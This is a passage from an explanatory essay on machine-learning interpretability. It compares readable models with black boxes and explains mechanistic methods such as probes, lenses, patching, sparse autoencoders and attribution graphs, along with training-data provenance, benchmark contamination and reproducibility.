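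The EBM with pairs did slightly better than both black boxes on four datasets and worse on two. The pairs helped most on bike rentals, where they halved the EBM's error, but that error was still 22% higher than the better black box's.

These models ran with default or fixed settings, which probably favors the EBM. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rated models on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053, using the Elo scale from chess. With default settings, the EBM scored 1202 and XGBoost 1229, so XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 54% of datasets. After tuning, the EBM scored 1236 and CatBoost, another method that adds up trees, scored 1475, so CatBoost would win on about 80%. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, but the benchmark also measured error.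 The best method on each dataset had on average 15% less error than the tuned EBM and 8% less than the tuned CatBoost. The tuned EBM did beat the tuned random forest, which is also a black box.

Simpler forms can lose much more. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within about 0.04 of the best model on five datasets but trailed by 0.10 on the sixth and 0.19 on the seventh. On the seventh, the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638, while the paper's own model, a neural network designed to be readable, scored 0.634.

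Other studies are closer to Rudin's view. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which combinations of many models beat trees and decision lists by only a limited margin.

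The choice among readable models matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers, and linear models were near the bottom. The ranking wasn't stable for predicting categories, so a developer has to try several models. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, a developer gives up by choosing a readable model.

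Rudin is right that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but the tuned results show that it is common enough to check for. That supports the weaker proposal, because fitting an EBM next to the black box takes little effort and shows the gap in accuracy for the task. Even then, accuracy on old records can overstate the black box's advantage in use, as with the asthma pattern.

### Readable forms that are hard to read

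Lipton's warning that no type of model is automatically simulatable applies to all of these forms. For trees, Lipton separates the size of the model from the work needed for one prediction. A tree with 20 levels of questions can have over a million endpoints, so a person could trace one customer through it but not read the whole tree. Billa and colleagues allowed at most six levels of questions, which means at most 64 endpoints.

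EBMs have a similar problem. By default, an EBM can include five pairs per feature, so the bike rental model, with 13 features, could have 78 graphs. Koike adds that the graphs are often too jagged to compare with what experts know. Koike's alternative, BAM, adds up a small number of smooth hills and valleys, each over at most two features. With 15 hills and valleys, BAM's error on bike rentals was 66.0, between the EBM's errors with and without pairs.

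Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. Readers also have to reason correctly about what the model shows, which takes technical skill and knowledge of the subject. A sparse linear model doesn't help if its inputs are numbers from another network that no one can interpret. Software can make a large decision tree useful again by extracting the few rules that apply to a case, or by comparing two neighbouring endpoints to show what would have changed the result. Sokol and Vogt consider such explanations truthful, even though they are produced after training, because they come directly from the model's structure.

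They also cite a finding that people tend to assume the first question in a tree is about the most important feature. The insurer could put BMI first in its tree without changing any prediction. A reader who made this mistake would think BMI mattered most, although smoking raises the average prediction by 20 and a high BMI raises it by only 6. Checking any disclosure therefore includes experiments on how readers interpret it.

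Additive models can mislead experts too. Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models*, study suppression, in which a model uses one feature to correct another. Suppose the insurer weighed customers in their clothes and also recorded the weight of the clothes. A good linear model would subtract the weight of the clothes by giving it a negative coefficient. A reader might conclude that people in heavy clothes have lower medical costs, even though the two are unrelated.

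### Images and language

Rules about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader, so readable image models need units larger than a pixel. Rudin describes networks with a prototype layer, which picks out typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network compares parts of a new image with these prototypes and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to predict the species. So far, these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on, though harder to train. The reader can see which patches the network matched but can't always tell which features made them similar.

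Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts instead. One part of the network estimates whether each concept, such as a red wing, is present. A simple function, usually linear, then computes the answer from these estimates. Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the answers.

The company Guide Labs has built an 8-billion-parameter language model of this kind, Steerling-8B. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain that no suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so they made one by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merging them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

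An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and computes a score for every possible token from it. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 unnamed learned features, and ε is the remainder. The step from h to the scores is linear, so each token's score is a sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. A person can read this sum term by term, as with a GA2M, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

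Madsen and colleagues stress that this sum is exact, but it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because ε is whatever k and u leave out. It matters more how small ε is and whether the concepts are named correctly. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to tokens came from concepts, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, so its contribution would be correct but its label would be misleading.

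The model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training, so the team also trained smaller models with and without concepts over a wide range of computing budgets. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow with scale. These are the developers' own results, and the company has a commercial interest in them because it offers Clarity, a platform that runs on the model (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

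Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have made the whole model understandable. The concept module holds only 4% of the parameters. The rest of the network determines which concepts are active, and it is as hard to read as in other language models. A user can learn that "sports" raised a word's score, but not how the network recognized that the text was about sports.

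## Showing how a trained neural network processes an input

Most neural networks have nothing like the concept module in Guide Labs' model. Anyone with a copy of such a network can record every number it computes, but must work out what the numbers mean and which of them affect the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this. Its methods support different claims, which people often confuse. For example, a method may show that a network contains a piece of information, but the network may not use it.

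### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer predicts the next token of a text in a single run through its layers, called a forward pass. One well-studied prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a good model continues with "Austin".

A program called a tokenizer splits this prompt into ten tokens: nine words and a colon. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. At this point, the list for "Dallas" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

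The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the list instead of replacing it:

m = h + Attention(h)

h′ = m + FeedForward(m)

Here h is the list at one token's position when it enters the layer, and h′ is the list when it leaves. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each block first rescales its input, a step called normalization.

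Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to an earlier position j (or to itself) is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ·kₙ / √d)

where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. This is how the position of "is", where the model has to predict the answer, can receive information about "Dallas" and "capital". Attention weights are easy to display as a grid of tokens, but a large weight shows only where a head took information from. It doesn't show what the information was or whether it changed the answer.

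The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Its neurons work much like the units in the insurer's small networks. Each one computes an activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. In most recent models the activation is a product of two numbers, so it can be positive or negative. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so the ten-token prompt produces about 4.6 million neuron activations across all layers.

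After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary contained only "Austin", "Texas" and "Houston", with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probability of "Austin" would be e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 84%. "Texas" would get 11% and "Houston" 4%.

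A developer can save all of these numbers in a log. This would provide much of what Creel calls run transparency but hardly any functional transparency, because the log has no explanation of what the 4.6 million activations represent.

### Finding out what information is present

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether layer 10 distinguishes French from other languages, a researcher records the residual stream there for many labeled texts and fits

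p = σ(w·h + b)

where p is the predicted probability that the text is French, w and b are the probe's parameters, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) limited its probes to a few neurons at a time to see how concentrated the information was. It covered more than 100 properties in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron responded only to French text, while another responded to six unrelated strings of words.

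Probes mislead people who assume that a network uses all the information a probe can find in it. Suppose one of the insurer's networks had a fourth unit that recorded whether the customer rents their home, with an output weight of 0. A probe would read this fact perfectly, although the unit has no effect on any prediction. A probe with many parameters can also learn the property by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on labels assigned to words at random. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and several other methods can produce plausible findings even about networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

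Another way to read the residual stream is to decode it into words before the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, as if the model stopped there. *Tracing facts through a language model*, a personal blog post, describes a demonstration where "France" briefly appeared around layer 5 and "Paris" reached 78% by layer 8. The lens needs no labeled examples, but it can return nonsense even when the information is there, because middle layers don't have to store it in the form that the last layer uses.

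Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, tries to correct for this. As *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains, it applies a Jacobian before the other two steps:

softmax(W · norm(Jh))

J is a matrix of how much a slight change in each number in the current layer changes each number in the last layer, and W is the unembedding matrix. Without J, the calculation is the logit lens. The main result, presented in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is a small, changing set of words that the model is using in its reasoning but has not written.

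Because a lens returns words from the vocabulary, it can miss information in other forms. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment that altered what the lens read as "Spanish". The model could no longer report that the text was Spanish or reason with that fact, but it still processed Spanish text automatically. An empty reading from the J-lens is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information.

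### Finding out what the network uses

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero or with its average and measure how the output changes.

The insurer's two small networks both predict 37 for a smoker with a high BMI. Setting the last unit to zero lowers the prediction to 17 in the network whose last weight is 20, and to 5 in the network whose last weight is 32. The networks make the same prediction for every customer, so telling them apart requires intervening or looking at the weights.

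Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input. If y₁ is the output for the input that supplies the activation, y₂ the output for the input that receives it, and y the output after the patch, the share of the difference that the patch restores is

(y − y₂) / (y₁ − y₂)

Both networks predict 37 for a smoker and 7 for a non-smoker, both with a high BMI. Patching copies one unit's activation at a time from the smoker's run into the non-smoker's. In the network whose last weight is 20, patching the first unit restores 33% of the difference between the two predictions, and patching the last unit restores 67%. In the other network, patching the last unit restores 107%, because it raises the prediction to 39, above the smoker's 37, and patching the middle unit restores −7%.

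With language models, y is usually the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Every patching result depends on which prompts the researcher contrasts. For example, a researcher could run the Dallas prompt, run it again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and patch activations from the first run into the second to see which ones change the answer from Sacramento to Austin. This would locate where the model represents the city or the state, but not where it represents that the question is about a capital, since both prompts ask for one.

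Ablation has other weaknesses. Setting a component to zero may give it a value it never takes in normal use, so the damage can come from the unusual value rather than the loss of information. Other components can also do the job of the one removed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so someone who removed them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

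### Splitting activations into learned features

An ablation shows that a component matters but not what it represents. Many neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons, called a direction.

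Two neurons can represent three concepts if their directions are 120° apart. Each concept's score is the dot product of its direction with the activations. When one concept is active, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5. A unit that turns negative totals into zero would remove those negative scores. When two concepts are active together, each scores only 0.5, so the scheme works best if few concepts are active at once. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small artificial networks learn arrangements like this.

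A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a second network that turns a list of activations h into a longer list f of learned features, and then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Df + b

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts A, D, a and b to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, and the second pushes most of the learned features to zero, so only a few describe any one token. Each column of D is one learned feature's direction. A researcher or another language model names each feature by examining the texts on which it is most active.

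λ is a design choice, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a worse copy. The copies have often been poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Whatever the copy omits gets no label at all. A sensible label is also weak evidence by itself, because sparse autoencoders are another of the methods that, according to Méloux and colleagues, can yield plausible results on random networks.

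### Tracing steps between learned features

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how researchers at Anthropic trace these links with attribution graphs.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which copies activations, a transcoder imitates what the feed-forward blocks do to them. Its learned features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones:

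ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ fₖ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here ŷₗ is the imitation of the feed-forward output at layer l, fₖ holds the learned features that take their input from layer k, and Dₖₗ contains what each of those features adds at layer l. Ameisen and colleagues call the model with these imitations in place of the real feed-forward blocks a replacement model.

For each prompt, they then adjust the replacement model until it gives exactly the original output. They fix the attention weights and the normalization at the values from the original run, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as error terms. With these parts fixed, one learned feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

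effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and everything else contributes −0.5, the total input is 3, and "say Austin" becomes active if its threshold is below 3.

The graph shows features and error terms as nodes and these effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning step removes nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. It typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough for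 all their purposes.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million learned features. On the Dallas prompt, the main path through the graph was:

1. Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate features related to Texas.
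2. Features for "capital" activate features that raise the logits of capital cities in general.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. They also raise the logit of "Austin" directly.
4. "Austin" gets the highest logit.

Another arrow went directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". So the model appears to work out the state as an intermediate step and also to use a direct association between the two cities.

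If the graph is right, changing the state should change the answer. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although features for places that aren't American states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. These results are much better evidence than the labels alone, because the matching capitals would be hard to explain if the Texas features had been present but played no part in the answer.

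Other tests have only partly matched predictions. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59, and found separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the approximate size would not, but it didn't reliably predict the new digit.

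### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including the Dallas example, come from that quarter. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that even in those cases the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

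The replacement model also doesn't always match the original. In tests on an 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder and no prompt-specific corrections gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But they also left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

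The corrected outputs match exactly only because the error terms make up every difference, as the remainder ε does in Steerling-8B. Matching outputs also don't show that two models work the same way, since the insurer's two networks give identical answers but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared how the original and the replacement respond to the same changes, and found that the responses generally agreed, with some deviations.

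The method's largest gap is attention. It fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why the attention heads moved it. In another prompt, the model was given the N and had to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention.

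Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections that hold for every prompt directly from the transcoder's weights, but many of the strongest connections linked features that seemed unrelated. A large weight has no effect if the two features it connects are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the results more sensible, but it also raised the ranking of some connections whose original weights were tiny.

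### Stages across the layers

The graphs suggest a rough order of processing. Ameisen and colleagues found that features tied to particular input words are common in early layers, and features that promote particular output words are common in late ones. The middle layers contain more abstract features, which are harder to label.

Experiments with other methods also support this view. In 2024, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark removed single layers from several language models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models usually kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy, but removing the first layer did far more harm. The researchers proposed four stages, in which a model combines tokens into words and phrases, builds features, forms candidate predictions and then sharpens the final one. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note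 that the representations Anthropic found with the J-lens lie in a band of intermediate layers, which fits the idea that a model's middle layers hold abstract representations.

The stages have no sharp boundaries. If neighbouring layers can be swapped without much damage, their functions must overlap. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's contribution to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. A typical language model probably processes words in its first and last layers and more abstract information in between. An auditor shouldn't assume that a given step, such as finding the state, happens at a particular depth in a new model.

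### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had mostly given up on interpreting neurons directly. In a 2023 study of a small language model, Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In a project the same year, OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most lenient measure.

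The replacement then had problems too. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe on raw activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Probes limited to about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In a separate study of 113 datasets, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues found no consistent advantage for probes built on sparse autoencoders. These results concern detection, and a method that detects poorly can still help people form hypotheses about a model. Other groups have continued with the approach, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes work on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

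In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had led the OpenAI project and co-written some of the early work on superposition, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the best-known examples of tangled neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, one famous neuron in the original model responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

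Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many meanings that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself".

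These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a generous judge would count as one job and a strict judge might count as three. The link between "do it yourself" and "diy" is obvious once someone points it out, but people can find a link between almost any two things if they look long enough.

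The follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses tests that depend less on judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though the alternative was random text, which makes the task easier. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

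Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts together about 1% of the time or less. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Because they used different models and a different test, their results are useful independent support for Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata and Tigges work.

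Even if each neuron is readable, the network may not be, because a single token can require too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take more than three days. The reply also points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out a shared expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%.

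That comparison is somewhat biased against neurons, since explaining one answer should take fewer of them than preserving all of a model's predictions. The reply itself credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful. Still, the reply identifies the right problem. In the Dallas case, the labels were a starting point, and most of the evidence came from the connections between features and the swaps that tested them.

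Other researchers were less impressed than the essay's admirers. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was harsher, estimating that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. These reactions came before the November papers, which replaced part of the hunch with measurements. The papers don't contradict Hilton, because describing each neuron doesn't explain what hundreds of thousands of them do together. All the published measurements are also on open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' private architectures.

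A practical advantage of using neurons is that there is no second network to train and no errors from copying the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so a trained classifier remains the better choice if detection is the only goal. Neurons were more useful for finding out how a change had affected a model. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

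## Showing how the model learned

To show how a model learned, a developer has to disclose the training data, the procedure that turned the data into parameters, and how the model changed during training. The finished network doesn't contain this history. For example, the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku developed from some body of text, seen in some order, but the parameters don't record which text or what order. Training-data attribution is a further step that identifies which examples caused a particular behaviour.

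### The data

A provenance record states where each part of the training data came from, what the developer did to it, and when the model was trained on it. The insurer might need only one sentence, stating which years of claims it used and which customers it excluded. A language model's record has to cover trillions of tokens, and the developer must keep it during training because, as *Tracing the Data Trail* points out, parameters don't link back to the text they were learned from. Sources can also change or disappear. Many developers now train on text generated by other models, whose own sources may be unknown.

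A few developers publish the data itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most complete releases, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It includes the mix of tokens for each stage of training, the code, the training logs and all the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters). It also includes the larger pools of text the team drew from (9 trillion tokens for the main stage), so outsiders can see what the team left out. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release of a model trained on AMD chips.

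Outsiders have used this openness to find a serious problem with Olmo 3's training data, which contained benchmark test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one training stage, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces had training items that posed the same task in different words. None of the standard filters the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

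To see whether such duplicates matter, they fine-tuned models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from another benchmark, MuSR. Scores on MuSR questions with no duplicates in that data rose by 10 to 11 points. The search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so this experiment doesn't measure how much duplicates raised Olmo 3's own scores. The search required access to the training data, so outsiders couldn't do the same for a model whose developer keeps its data secret.

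Open data also allows people to search for training text that matches a model's answer, and Ai2 (2025) offers a tool for this called OlmoTrace. A match doesn't show that a document influenced the answer, although a reader could infer that it does from Ai2's description of the tool as "tracing model outputs back to training data in real time" (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison). Thousands of documents may contain "Austin is the capital of Texas", and matching doesn't show which of them mattered. A document that says "the Texas legislature meets in Austin" may have taught the model the same fact without matching its answer.

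### The procedure

Large language models usually go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, for example, Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as maths and coding, and another 50 or 100 billion tokens prepared the model for long inputs. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continued with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

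A disclosure that covers only pretraining can miss much of how a model learned. *How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints of the earlier OLMo 2 models on how-to instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.4 after pretraining, 22.3 after midtraining and 27.4 after post-training. It gained most of its final score after pretraining, even though pretraining used nearly all of the tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 1.6, 6.4 and 6.0 after the same three stages.

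### Would a rerun give the same model?

An auditor could check a training record by training the model again, but the result may differ even if the record is right. In a simple case, the result would be the same. Suppose a model predicts the same number, θ, for everyone, and the developer fits it by least squares to the values 2, 4 and 9. The loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so small downhill steps from any starting value lead to the mean, 5.

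Now suppose the model's prediction is the product of two parameters, a × b, making it a tiny two-layer network. The loss is lowest wherever ab = 5. Starting from a = 1 and b = 1, small downhill steps end near 2.24 and 2.24. Starting from 3 and 1, they end near 3.23 and 1.55. These two solutions give the same prediction, but in a deep network, different solutions can give different predictions on new inputs. The random seed, which determines the starting parameters and usually the order of the data, is therefore part of the training procedure.

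A convex loss doesn't guarantee the same result in practice either. Roscher and colleagues note that shortcuts such as stopping early can make the solution less transparent, since training may end before the loss reaches its minimum. Fixing the seed doesn't always make a run repeatable, because computers round their results and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may not always use the same order, and tiny differences can grow over a long run.

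Large models usually cost too much to retrain in full. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Repeating a short stretch of training is a cheaper check. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a suite of language models with 386 saved training states and a record of the data order, so anyone can resume training from one state and see whether it leads to the next.

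Such checks need accurately labeled checkpoints. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the main published version of OLMo 2 1B didn't match the last checkpoint of the midtraining run it was supposed to come from. The 7B and 13B models each merge several midtraining runs, so no single series of checkpoints leads to either finished model.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that research findings, even high-level ones, can also depend on the seed, and that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features. They also cite evidence that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, even though the components that carry them out can change. A claim that a model finds the state before the capital is therefore more likely to hold if the model is retrained than a claim about a particular neuron.

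### What checkpoints show that a loss curve hides

Developers usually follow training with a loss curve, a graph of average prediction error over time. Most of the curve is smooth, but averaging may be hiding sudden drops. Suppose the training examples fall into ten equally common kinds, and the loss on each kind drops suddenly from 2 to 1 in a different tenth of the run. The average then falls in ten small steps of 0.1, which look much like a steady decline. A developer who kept checkpoints can use them to measure the loss on each kind separately.

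Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found a way to do this without choosing the kinds in advance. They group examples whose losses change at the same time. Because one example may need several skills, they also divide its loss change among different directions of movement in the space of parameters:

change in L(x) ≈ Σ (b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ), summed over directions b

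L(x) is the loss on example x, ∇L(x) is its gradient (how much the loss changes with each parameter), and Δθ is the change in the parameters between two checkpoints. The full method adds a correction for curvature. In a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as ones and tens. Grouping them by direction also showed when the model learned to carry a digit.

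The best-known abrupt change during the training of language models is the formation of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022. These attention heads help transformers continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Harry Potter", for example, a later "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Potter" also contains information about "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the induction head in the later layer attends to that position and raises the logit of "Potter".

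Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. The loss curve also had a small bump. Models with only one layer can't form these heads and didn't show the sudden change. For larger models, however, most of the evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning was that the two appeared together.

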